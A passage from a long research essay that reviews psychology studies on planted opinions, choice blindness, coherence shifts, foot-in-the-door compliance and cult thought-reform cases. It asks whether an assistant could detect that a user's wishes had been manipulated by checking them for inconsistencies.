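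In 2026 Data Colada examined the data behind another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 paper on deadlines written with Klaus Wertenbroch. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) concluded that someone had severely tampered with or fabricated the data for one experiment, and *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) concluded that someone had altered students' grades in another. The journal retracted the paper in September. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his surviving records. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) also mentions an earlier retraction, of a 2012 paper on dishonesty, and expressions of concern about papers from 2004 and 2008.

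None of these notices concerns the 2003 paper, and the Data Colada posts of 2026 do not discuss it. But the paper dates from the same period, and the data from its second experiment no longer exist. In 2013 Uri and colleagues tested the paper's published *p*-values for selective reporting and found no sign of it, but the test could not rule out false data because it assumed the reported numbers were real. The independent studies are therefore safer to rely on, and they support a smaller and more variable effect than the one Ariely and colleagues reported.

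### Defending an answer one never gave

Most people have never thought about what price they would put on a noise. Political opinions should be harder to plant, and the evidence on them comes from a different method. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used a card trick to hand them the other one. Strandberg (2020) recounts in *The malleability of political attitudes* that in most of these trials people accepted the wrong face and explained why they preferred it. Afterward, almost all of them said that they would notice such a switch. The researchers called the failure to notice it choice blindness. The explanations are confabulations, which are reasons that people give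 sincerely but that cannot be the real ones, in this case because they had chosen the other face.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used the method to test whether a planted opinion lasts. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment, such as a proposal to return control of schools from local authorities to the state. An experimenter then went over four of their answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these marks to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to oppose it. Participants read out each statement and said where their mark was. Half of them also had to explain why they held the view. Everyone could change any answer by pressing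 a button.

Participants corrected 48 percent of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. A few minutes later they rated the same statements on paper, mixed in with new ones, and they did so again about a week later. Strandberg and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 232 people. The table gives the percentage of answers that ended up on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original view. The third row combines the first two.

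| Type of answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Replication, minutes later | Replication, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73 | 41 | 67 | 47 |
| Altered and corrected | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| All altered answers | 43 | 26 | 36 | 27 |
| Not altered | 11 | 12 | 13 | 17 |

The first row exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept the change when they had been unsure, and weakly held opinions might have drifted more anyway. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 56 out of 100 for the altered answers they accepted and 70 for those they corrected. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with the unaltered ones, because the tablet chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, a single false record of their own opinion left people on the other side of the question a week later in about one extra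 case in seven in the first experiment, and one in ten in the replication. The average shift after a week was a modest 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, but it came from a few minutes' exposure, with no argument from anyone else and no follow-up.

The new opinions lasted partly because people defended them. Among those who accepted an altered answer, the shift in opinion minutes later was about 50% larger if they had explained their view, and after a week it was almost twice as large (roughly 20 points rather than 10). The experimenter supplied no arguments and asked only why they held that opinion. The length of the explanation made no difference for these people, but among those who eventually corrected an altered answer, people who had spent longer on the answer shifted further toward it. Strandberg and colleagues had noticed informally that people in this second group often began to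 argue for the false answer before correcting it.

If an assistant checks the teacher's preference by asking why she wants the acquaintance to have the house, her answer could reveal that the wish doesn't fit the rest of her values, but the question might also strengthen a wish the acquaintance planted. In these experiments, people who had to give reasons caught slightly more of the false answers than those who didn't (53 percent against 44 in the first experiment and 56 against 46 in the second), but the effect of being asked wasn't statistically reliable in either. When people failed to catch a false answer, giving reasons for it strengthened it.

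Strandberg and colleagues explain the result by self-perception, the idea that people often work out their own attitudes as they would someone else's, by looking at what they have said and done. Someone who sees a false record of her opinion and then hears herself defend it has two pieces of evidence that she holds it. Minutes later, participants' ratings had moved about halfway from their original answer to the false one, as they would if participants gave equal weight to their memory and the record. The researchers therefore don't regard the participants as irrational. They even find the result encouraging in a polarized society, because it shows that people can find reasons for views they thought they opposed.

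In the replication, people who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers corrected more of the alterations, as did those with strong or confident opinions. Interest in politics made no difference. These results give some support to Shah's view that people can use explicit reasoning to notice when something is wrong, although people at every skill level also reasoned when they defended altered answers they had failed to notice.

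Researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times, including with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. During the 2016 election, Strandberg's group also gave American voters false feedback about their answers, and the voters then expressed less polarized views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. There is less evidence that the change lasts. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces in which preferences shifted at first but not a week later. Their own two experiments agree closely with each other, but both come from one laboratory, and most participants were in their early twenties.

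### Adjusting the reasons to fit the choice

In both lines of research, people made their later answers about something agree with their first answer about it. For a planted wish to become coherent with a person's other values, she would also have to adjust her views about other things. Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak studied this kind of adjustment, which they called a coherence shift, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004).

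Researchers asked people to rate features of a job, such as the salary, the commute and the office, and later to choose between two job offers that combined those features. Neither offer was better in every respect. As people moved toward a decision, they began to rate the good features of the job they favored as better and more important, and its drawbacks as less important. When the researchers gave one offer a better location, people's ratings of its other features tended to improve too, though those features had not changed.

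The explanation treats a decision as a network in which each judgment supports some judgments and conflicts with others. Reasons and preferences influence each other: a short commute is a reason to take the job, and leaning toward the job makes a long commute look bearable. The network settles when most of its parts agree. By then the person clearly prefers one option, and their reasons all seem to favor it, even if the choice was close at the start. Holyoak and Simon had earlier found the same pattern when people judged a fictional libel case. People's opinions on separate points of fact and law were largely unrelated at first, but by the end those opinions supported the verdict they reached.

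This would help the acquaintance a lot. Suppose he persuades the teacher that he needs a home more urgently than her daughter does. As she leans toward giving him the house, she may start to see her daughter's missed visits as neglect and her promise to her husband as something she said to comfort a dying man, even if the acquaintance never mentioned either. If an assistant later asked her about the daughter and the promise, both answers would support her wish to give him the house.

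However, the adjustments may not last. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk, Bleicher and Holyoak, 2008) used the job offers again and found that the altered ratings tended to drift back after the decision. People seem to bring their values into line to make a choice, and then partly revert. If the same happened to the teacher, her assistant might learn more by asking about her daughter some weeks after she had decided about the house. But each time she thought about the house again, she might bring her values back into line in the same way.

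### How far does the adjustment spread?

Ariely and colleagues looked for wider effects of their anchors and found none. At the end of the third experiment, they asked people to rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, buying spoiled milk and having a blood test. People who demanded more money for the noise did not rank it as any more annoying. In the experiment with three anchors, they asked people to choose between the noise and having a finger squeezed painfully in a vise, and again the anchors had no significant effect.

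This was not because anchors work only on money. In an experiment at Berkeley, Ariely and colleagues offered 59 people a choice between an unpleasant noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. They first asked some people whether they would prefer the drink to one minute of noise, and others whether they would prefer it to three. Those asked about three minutes were later willing to endure an average of 162 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, compared with 82 seconds for those asked about one minute. Both groups would endure more noise to avoid a larger drink. Ariely and colleagues concluded that the "web of consistency" people draw from their choices may be narrow. Someone who has put a high price on a wine will put a higher one on a better wine, but may not change her mind about trading it for something else.

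A planted preference that has been made consistent with only a few other choices can still conflict with the rest. For example, an anchor might lead a participant to demand $6 for the noise, even though she would put up with missing her bus for $4 and still thinks that missing the bus is worse than the noise. These answers form a cycle. She prefers missing the bus with $4 to being left alone, and being left alone to the noise with $5. But she should prefer the noise with $5 to missing the bus with $4, because the noise is less unpleasant and pays more. A tester would find this cycle by asking about both the noise and the bus, but not by asking about the noise alone.

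That assumes she already has a price for missing her bus. If she doesn't, she has to make one up when the tester asks, and she may choose one that fits the $6 she has just demanded. If Ariely and colleagues' account is right, that answer would then become a precedent too. A thorough inconsistency test might therefore create some of the coherence it measures. Ariely and colleagues did not ask for prices for the other annoyances, so their results don't show whether this would happen. The risk should be lower when the tester asks about things the person already has firm views on, since those views are less likely to change.

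The opinion experiments leave a similar gap. Strandberg and colleagues measured whether people's views on the altered statements changed, but not whether their views on related matters did. Someone who came to oppose state control of schools may have kept every belief that had once led her to favor it. The researchers suggest that the change may have faded partly because such beliefs pulled the altered opinion back into line with them. Other possible causes they mention are friends, family, the news and ordinary forgetting. They could not tell these causes apart, and they leave for future research how a false belief about one's attitudes fits into a wider set of beliefs.

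If the altered opinion lasts, the person may misremember what she used to think, which would make the change harder to detect. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people who changed a belief came to remember their earlier belief as closer to the new one. The assistant therefore can't establish a baseline just by asking the teacher what she used to want, because she might sincerely answer that she had always had doubts about leaving the house to her daughter. A letter or an old will would not be distorted by her memory.

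Most of these experiments also gave the original values a good chance to recover, because participants saw the false answer once and then went back to their usual lives for a week. Strandberg and colleagues expect that extra arguments for the new position would move people closer to it. The teacher's acquaintance can supply such arguments whenever he visits, and he can notice which of her old views still conflict with the new position.

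## Why does gradual persuasion leave fewer contradictions than sudden pressure?

If someone persuades the teacher in a single evening to give away her house, she wakes up the next day with a new wish and all her old opinions. She still trusts her daughter and thinks people should keep their promises. If the same change takes two years, she has time between conversations to adjust these opinions, so the new wish may never conflict much with the rest of what she thinks.

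### A model of the gap

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a 100-point scale measures both how strongly the teacher wants the acquaintance to have her house and how far her related attitudes, taken together, support this wish. Both start at 20. The acquaintance wants to raise the wish to 60. Each week, the teacher's related attitudes close half the gap between them and the wish.

If he moves the wish by 40 points at once, the gap is 40 in the first week, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. If he instead moves it by 4 points a week for ten weeks, the gap starts at 4. It shrinks to 2 by the second week, when the next step raises it to 6. The gap grows by less each week and never exceeds 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 8.

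| Week | Gap after one jump of 40 points | Gap with weekly steps of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 7.99 |

If persuasion moves one attitude *s* points each week, and related attitudes close a share *r* of their gap with it each week, that gap never exceeds *s*/*r*.

Both routes produce the same total conflict, with weekly gaps that add up to 80 by the time they vanish. The gradual steps only spread the conflict out, which matters if people overlook small conflicts. Someone whose answers vary by ten points from one day to the next will hardly notice a gap of 8 but would probably notice a gap of 40. The table shows that from the fourth week on, the sudden change leaves the smaller gap. In this model, sudden pressure produces a large contradiction for only a few weeks, so a tester who arrives months later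 will find almost nothing in either case.

This depends on the related attitudes moving toward the wish. If they close only a tenth of the gap each week, ten small steps leave a gap of 26 points. If they don't move at all, the steps leave a gap of 40, the same as the jump. The related attitudes could also pull the wish back toward them. If they stay at 20 and the wish loses half its distance from them each week, the acquaintance's weekly steps never move it more than 8 points from where it started, and it drifts back when he stops visiting.

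### Do related attitudes follow?

In the survey experiments by Coppock and Green, changing a targeted opinion mostly didn't change related ones, and waiting didn't seem to help. A month later, the targeted opinions were still different, but the effects on related opinions remained close to zero. The corrected figures in the *Errata* put the average effect on related opinions at −1.7 percent of the effect on the targeted ones. Only nine of 144 tests found a significant change in a related opinion, and chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5 percent threshold. In the model, by contrast, related opinions close 94 percent of a gap within four weeks.

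Telling people that two issues are connected may not make a change in one belief spread to the other. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, a preregistered experiment with 2,414 Americans, facts about income inequality or social mobility strongly changed beliefs about that topic. Other beliefs stayed the same, even though the researcher told some participants that the two issues were linked. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt mapped the connections between attitudes, predicted which attitudes would shift when another changed, and tested the predictions in two experiments with about 3,000 people each. Keskintürk counts their results among the evidence that changing one attitude has only a weak effect on others.

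There is also little sign that related attitudes hold a targeted one in place. Theories of belief systems imply that an attitude with many connections should be harder to change. *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) reports three experiments with American conservatives and liberals in which more connected attitudes did not appear harder to change. So a short political message usually seems to change one opinion without changing related ones, and the related ones don't prevent the change. That leaves a gap between the opinions, though people seem comfortable with such gaps. In one of Coppock and Green's experiments, 30 percent of participants wanted both smaller government and more social spending, as did 24 percent in the replication.

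But other people can help close the gap. When Coppock and Green prompted participants to be more consistent, those who preferred smaller government came to want slightly less spending. The researchers suspect that politicians' opinions come to match in the same way. Changing one opinion doesn't change the others, but the people around a politician notice inconsistencies and complain. Coppock and Green also mention an exception, an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which canvassers talked with voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights. The voters' opinions on gay rights changed too.

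This suggests a different reason why slow persuasion might leave fewer contradictions. A patient acquaintance can work on the teacher's other attitudes one at a time and bring up whatever still doesn't fit, even if those attitudes don't adjust by themselves between visits. In that case *r* depends largely on his effort. An assistant that points out a clash might even help him, if the teacher resolves it by giving up her old value.

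### From small requests to large ones

Most research on stepwise influence concerns requests rather than attitudes. The foot-in-the-door technique involves getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one. Dolinski's *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016) describes the first experiments on it, published in 1966. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives and asked whether a few men could come into their home to list and classify all their household products. When this was the first request, 22 percent agreed, compared with 53 percent of women who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. Familiarity with the caller explained little of the difference. The rate was 33 percent among women who had agreed to answer questions that the caller then postponed, and 28 percent among those who had only heard about the organization.

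In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to let them put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yard. Of 24 people who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed. Two weeks before the billboard request, a different person had asked four other groups either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of the 25 people first asked to display a small safe-driving sign, 76 percent agreed to the billboard. In each of the other three groups, 47 to 48 percent agreed, even in the group whose first request differed from the billboard in both topic and task. A petition about scenery is hardly a step toward a billboard about driving, so the first request may have made people more cooperative in general.

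Later studies found much smaller effects. On a scale where 0 means the first request made no difference and 1 means it fully determined the response, the soap questions had an effect of about 0.3 and the small safe-driving sign about 0.6. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) found an effect of just 0.17 under the best conditions, and only when the requests served a good cause. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* notes that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. It reports a direct replication in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013. People had also become less willing to comply in general.

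The technique still works in some settings. In an experiment by Dolinski, a man asked passersby for directions to a street that didn't exist, and they had to tell him they couldn't help. A little further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes. Fifty-eight percent agreed, compared with 34 percent of people who hadn't been asked for directions.

These results give the gap model limited support. If people needed time between steps to adjust their other attitudes, the technique should work better after a longer delay, but the 1984 meta-analysis found no relationship between the length of the delay and the size of the effect. Either the adjustment happens quickly or people comply without it.

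### Self-perception or commitment?

There are two main explanations for why a small favor leads to a larger one. One is self-perception, which also featured in the research on choice blindness. Someone who has done a favor without pressure or reward concludes that she must be the kind of person who does such things, and the larger request fits this new view of herself. The other is commitment, which the psychologist Robert Cialdini emphasizes. She remembers agreeing before and wants to be consistent, whether or not her view of herself has changed.

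If the teacher has come to see herself as someone who looks after the acquaintance, that self-image could affect her answers to many other questions and make them consistent. If she is only keeping her word, her other values may be unchanged, and a tester checking for inconsistencies can still find the remaining conflict.

Some of the evidence favors self-perception. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues telephoned people and asked them to take part in a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, 64 percent of the unpaid participants agreed to a 25-minute interview about household products, compared with 33 percent of the paid participants and 45 percent of people who had received no earlier request. A person who did the first favor for money has no reason to conclude that she is helpful. But she has also committed herself to less, so commitment could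 also explain the result.

Donald Gorassini and James Olson tested self-perception more directly by measuring it. People who had spent a few minutes helping to prepare an experiment rated themselves as more altruistic than a control group did, and were more willing to take part in a long experiment afterward. But those who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely to agree than the control group. The extra agreement came from those whose view of themselves hadn't changed.

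Cialdini, Trost and Newsom found that whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one depends on how much they value consistency. They measured this with a questionnaire, then asked participants to fill in a 50-item survey. Some were first asked three quick questions about television. Among people who valued consistency highly, the quick questions raised agreement to the survey from 50 to 66 percent. Among the rest, 68 percent agreed after the quick questions and 71 percent agreed without them. The groups had only 50 to 70 people each, so these figures are rough, but the pattern is what we would expect if commitment were the cause.

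Dolinski raises another problem for the self-perception explanation. In most studies, several days pass between the requests, and participants grant and refuse dozens of other favors in that time. If each one changed how they saw themselves, their self-image would fluctuate far more than it does. He suggests that people grant small requests automatically and ask themselves what kind of person they are only when the large request arrives and they remember the earlier one. If so, their self-image doesn't change during the interval, and they construct a consistent picture of themselves when they decide on the large request.

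*Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* does report a change in a related attitude. In its field experiment, people who had agreed to address envelopes for an environmental group were more in favor of protecting the environment one to three weeks later than people who had received no such request. Those who had agreed were also more willing to spend several hours building a hiking trail. But the researchers measured attitudes in some people and willingness in others, so they couldn't show that one caused the other. The people who agreed to address envelopes may also have cared more about the environment from the start.

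On balance, this research supports commitment as the explanation more than a lasting change in self-image. That is mildly encouraging for inconsistency tests, because it suggests that people who give in step by step often keep their old values. But nearly all of these experiments involved just one small step and one large one, and two years of visits might have a different effect.

### Do small steps lead further?

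Dolinski notes that new totalitarian regimes rarely demand extremely immoral acts at first, but raise their demands over time. Experiments on dishonesty have had mixed results on whether this works better than asking for everything at once. In a study by David Welsh and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved math problems for money. One group could earn $0.25 per correct answer at first and more in each later round, while another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50 per answer. People cheated more when the temptation grew gradually. The researchers think people find small offenses easy to justify and, with practice, learn to justify large ones, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*. The effect was weaker in people whom the researchers had made more vigilant.

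*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports the opposite result from four experiments. In one, described in Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a contract. Some could invite a public official to a banquet and only later offer the serious bribe, a private vacation. Others could offer the vacation right away, and their odds of doing so were 4.82 times higher. The results may differ because the early rounds in the math experiment made cheating slightly more tempting each time, whereas the banquet was already a small bribe and may have put people on their guard.

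Both studies measured what people did, not whether their values were still consistent afterward. A direct test of the gap model would shift the same opinion by the same amount at two speeds, then measure related attitudes.

### Growth is gradual too

Even if small steps leave fewer contradictions, they aren't a sign of manipulation, because education and moral growth also happen in small steps. Suppose a man starts buying eggs from better farms, reads about how farmers keep pigs, gives up pork, and three years later is a vegetarian. His views may have moved 40 points without a gap ever exceeding 8. Good teachers deliberately work this way, and don't introduce algebra until their pupils are comfortable with arithmetic. Even the foot-in-the-door technique has raised money for cancer charities from people who may well have been glad to give. To tell growth from corruption, we need a test other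 than speed, such as whether anyone misled the person.

Honest change can also be sudden and full of contradictions. Someone who loves her dog may realize one evening that she pays for pigs to live in conditions she would never accept for him. Her new conviction clashes with what she cooks, what she buys and what she has always told her children, and she may need months to sort it out. A tester who treated large contradictions as a sign of manipulation would suspect her, but would pass the teacher who had two years of visits.

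## What do the disputed cult "brainwashing" cases show?

The experiments so far lasted minutes or weeks, and none was meant to change a person's whole outlook. Governments and religious movements have tried to do that, sometimes for years. In 2018 Dai mentioned cults as a possible case where manipulators had already defeated people's ability to check their own thinking. Scholars have disagreed since the 1950s about how well such attempts work. The teacher's problem arises here too, because a member who is consistent and gives good reasons for her commitment could be a sincere convert or the victim of very thorough control.

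### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" around 1950 as a translation of a Chinese expression for political re-education. The Chinese Communists called their program thought reform. They used it mostly on their own people, in universities, offices and prisons, but also on Westerners they had arrested as spies. Some of these Westerners told reporters when they reached Hong Kong that they had deserved their punishment and that their captors had been lenient, although there was no evidence that they had committed the crimes they confessed to.

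Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) drew on interviews with 25 of these Westerners, 13 of them missionaries, and 15 Chinese intellectuals. Lifton, a psychiatrist, usually met the Westerners within days of their release, spent 15 to 20 hours with each, and visited many of them again three or four years later. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied 15 American civilians, also with a gap of three to five years. They chose people who had felt the full force of thought reform and had either changed their views or resisted, and did not seek a representative sample.

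WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing* describes the four stages that Lifton identified in the program: emotional assault, leniency, confession and re-education. Interrogators confronted the prisoner with his supposed crimes and made him recount his whole life in China. In the cell, other prisoners sat in a circle around him and denounced him, since their own release depended on their progress. After months of this, a judge might turn kind and encourage him to confess. Lifton thought the program was powerful because it mixed force with moral appeal, as prisoners constantly heard that they could become better people.

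Few changes of belief outlasted release. Lifton regarded only one of his 25 Westerners, a French Jesuit he calls Father Simon, as a successful convert. The figure is approximate, because elsewhere in the book he writes that he first met Simon on the follow-up trip. Most of the others had become more hostile to Communism than before prison, though Lifton believed they were still struggling with fear, guilt and ideas their captors had planted. Schein and colleagues found nobody who had switched their basic loyalty to the Communists. Schein had earlier interviewed American soldiers returning from prison camps in Korea and concluded that their captors were good at controlling prisoners' behavior but poor at changing their beliefs.

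### Would a test have caught the changes?

Schein and colleagues sorted the former prisoners by how deeply the experience had affected them. Three of their patterns bear on inconsistency tests.

| Pattern | What happened after release | Likely result of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Confession without belief | The person knew that the confession was false or forced | A clash, if the person felt safe to speak |
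| New attitudes grafted onto old ones | The person repeated Communist slogans, then dropped them within a few weeks to a year | A clash |
| New attitudes that fitted the rest | The person kept at least some of the new outlook | Little or nothing |

In the second group, the prisoners' new attitudes conflicted with others they had kept. They sounded to listeners like broken records until they got home, could check what their captors had told them, and noticed the conflict. This leftover conflict fits the case for inconsistency tests well. The people in the third group were calmer, used less jargon and felt less need to persuade anyone. They had come to reject ambition and money as goals, and some worried that buying a few prints or a house was self-indulgent. Some still wavered over whether prison had been therapy or torture, but others had settled the question, and a tester would have found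 little inconsistency in them.

Tests would therefore have caught the common, shallow changes and missed the rare, deep ones. But the evidence for this is thin. It comes from only 15 people, and Schein and colleagues interviewed them years later, when it was already clear whose views had lasted. Knowing this may have influenced the interviewers' judgment of whose views had originally fitted together.

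The tester would also have needed privacy. One prisoner prepared answers hours ahead in case his cellmates asked what he was thinking. Another had only one honest conversation in three and a half years, at night, with a cellmate who said he was innocent and asked whether he should make up a crime. A tester who questioned these men in front of their cellmates would have heard consistent answers that the men did not believe. Privacy is easier to arrange for the teacher, as long as her assistant can speak to her when her acquaintance is out of the room.

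The most instructive case is Father Simon, who resisted fiercely at first and once listed ten things he must never mention. Six months later he had mentioned them all. He came to believe in his own guilt, handed in a daily diary of his changing thoughts, and by the end was afraid of being free. When Lifton met him three and a half years after his release, he called prison one of the best times of his life and said he had accepted the Communists' views on everything except religion, where he reported a "deadlock".

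An inconsistency test would presumably have found the deadlock between Simon's Christianity and his attraction to Communism. But many Christians who were never held in a Chinese prison are also drawn to Communism, so the conflict alone would not show that he had been manipulated. Simon was also reconciling the two. He saw his guilt as a form of Christian humility and the prison's methods of self-criticism as useful for religious life.

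He also repaired his views when someone challenged them. A fellow Jesuit, hoping to shock him out of his beliefs, showed him what the Chinese press had printed about him, including accusations of sexual misconduct. Simon was surprised and rather angry with the Communists, but then decided that they had a justice department that wanted the truth and a propaganda department that exaggerated. He later conceded that the Communists did sometimes lie, though less than their opponents. If the teacher's assistant pointed out a contradiction to her, she might likewise concede a small point and find a way to keep her other beliefs.

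Most of the other changes faded after the prisoners returned to friends and colleagues who disagreed with Communism. More might have lasted if the prisoners had stayed in China, among people who repeated the new ideas to them every day. Schein and colleagues believed that thought reform had worked on parts of the Chinese population. Lifton could not check this properly because his Chinese subjects had all left the mainland, often out of dislike for the program. Lifton (1968) later wrote that these intellectuals had passed through a series of beliefs and attachments, each of which they could readily abandon for another. The teacher, unlike the prisoners, is still in the situation that changed her, because her acquaintance keeps visiting.

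### From prisons to new religions

In the 1970s, parents and journalists began to use brainwashing to explain why young people were joining new religious movements such as the Unification Church. Then, in November 1978, Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) recalls that people asked why educated adults would kill themselves because a man like Jones told them to, and that mind control seemed to be the answer. But some of the dead had not agreed to die. Nearly 300 were under 17, and guards or other members shot several people who tried to escape.

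Public opinion was a poor guide after that. In January 1979, researchers asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of religious movements that included one the researchers had invented. One in ten said they had heard of it, and more than a quarter disliked it. Scholars were divided. According to Barker, those who saw members as helpless victims were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while most sociologists dismissed the idea.

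Margaret Singer, a psychologist who often testified in court, was the best-known defender of the brainwashing model. She and the sociologist Richard Ofshe held that persuasion techniques could overcome a person's free will without physical force. Courts at the time described the process as using exhaustion, peer pressure and a show of authority in a controlled environment until the person could no longer think independently and broke off old relationships.

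In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. The task force finished its report in November 1986, and in May 1987 one of the association's boards rejected it for lacking scientific rigor and an evenhanded approach. An outside reviewer objected that the word "brainwashing" explained nothing. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position, so it did not decide whether groups could do what Singer described. Opponents of the model have often cited the rejection as a verdict against it.

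In 1988 prosecutors charged Steven Fishman with defrauding federal courts of settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. Fishman pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology's influence had helped to cause his state of mind. In *United States v. Fishman*, Judge Jensen (1990) excluded their testimony about thought reform. The rule at the time required an expert's theory to be generally accepted in its field, and Jensen had received equal numbers of statements from reputable scholars for and against the theory.

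Jensen wrote that nobody can observe free will directly, so psychologists have to infer coercion from how people generally behave in a situation. Some people give money to a harmless beggar and others don't, but nearly everyone hands it over when a mugger holds a knife to their throat, so we conclude that the threat overcame their will. Scholars agreed about the mugger, but they disagreed about whether persuasion without force can also overcome someone's will.

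The ruling's account of the history has weaknesses. Jensen writes that Lifton and Schein had found brainwashing "remarkably effective", which is hard to reconcile with one convert in 25, and he dates the association's rejection of the report to October 1988. Other American judges have since relied on his conclusion. That conclusion concerns what a jury may hear from an expert, so a theory could fail this standard because scholars had not yet settled whether it was true.

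### How many guests joined and stayed?

Jensen's comparison suggests measuring the power of a cult's methods by counting how many of the people exposed to them give in. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, had already done this for the Unification Church. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes how she followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did had left by their own choice within two years.

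According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent of guests joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later, so about 60 percent of those who joined had left by then. An American study of 104 potential recruits had similar results. Barker also interviewed members chosen at random from a membership list, for eight hours or more each, and lived in the movement's centers for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a catalog of data on British religion, also lists her surveys of 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

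Barker concluded that the methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible. By Jensen's standard, the workshop was much closer to the beggar than to the mugger. The low figures are more striking because the guests were volunteers, and so probably more open to the movement than most people.

Critics of the movement thought 4 percent was a lot. About 1 percent of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian rallies answered the call to come forward, and they then went home to their jobs and families, whereas the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries. The London workshops may also have been milder than the movement's camp at Boonville in California, which had a reputation for especially systematic recruitment.

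More basically, the numbers can't rule out manipulation. Most guests will resist a method that works only on people with a particular weakness, but it may still have done to the remaining 40 what Singer thought it did. A swindler who writes to 1,000 people and cheats 40 of them has still cheated those 40. Barker herself doubted that either complete control or completely free choice could explain why people joined, and looked for a combination of influences from inside and outside the person.

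### One commitment, two readings

Barker met a young man named Matthew at the church's London headquarters. He had a good history degree from Cambridge but had given up his career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street. He believed Moon was the Messiah and was willing to marry a stranger who might not speak his language. Members like him said they had joined freely, and their lives were consistent with what they said.

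People who took members at their word saw Matthew as a genuine convert because he was intelligent, could explain himself, and made sacrifices for what he believed. The same facts alarmed the movement's opponents. They thought an intelligent man with good prospects would never have chosen this life, so his calm explanations showed how thorough the control was.

Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, analyzes how the second reading is shielded from counterevidence. If cults coerce their members and may take away their capacity to make decisions, a member has no standing to claim that he is exercising religious freedom, and his consistent answers count as symptoms. *The Brainwashing Myth*, by a scholar of religion, similarly calls brainwashing an untestable hypothesis. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a member's doubts as the old self breaking through and his certainty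 as proof that the old self is gone. But the first reading can be shielded in the same way. If a consistent, reasoned faith always proves a free conversion, nobody could ever discover a case of thorough control.

A convert's coherence doesn't favor either side, because both expect it equally. The defenders expect a sincere convert to have brought his life into line with his beliefs, and the opponents expect a successful program to have done this for him. Incoherence would have been more informative. If Matthew had praised Moon in public but privately asked Barker to help him escape, as she briefly thought he might, the case for control would have been much stronger.

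Janja Lalich's theory of "bounded choice" is the closest this literature comes to describing coherent manipulation. In *The Violent Outcomes of Ideological Extremism*, Lalich recalls that she was independent and hard-headed and would have laughed at the idea of being under someone's control. She then spent more than ten years as a true believer in the Democratic Workers Party, a radical political group. She later became a sociologist and compared two groups, including Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves together in 1997. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* names four elements that work together: a charismatic leader, an all-embracing belief system, a system of control and a system of influence. They can produce a "self-sealing system" that keeps out evidence against the beliefs, while everything else reinforces them.

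In Lalich (2004), the member eventually becomes a small copy of this system. She refuses to consider other ideas or options, and her values shift with her beliefs. On this account she still makes choices, but only among the options the group has left open. We would expect her to do well on an inconsistency test, because anything that might contradict her beliefs has already been shut out or reinterpreted.

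That makes the theory hard to confirm from her answers. Plenty of devout or political people ignore evidence against their views without belonging to anything like Heaven's Gate. A tester would learn more by examining the group, for example whether it punishes questions or cuts members off from their families. Lalich's own history is valuable evidence that an able person can live inside such a system and feel that she has found her purpose. But she explains it after leaving and training as a sociologist, and a member who had stayed would explain it differently.

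### Zablocki and his critics

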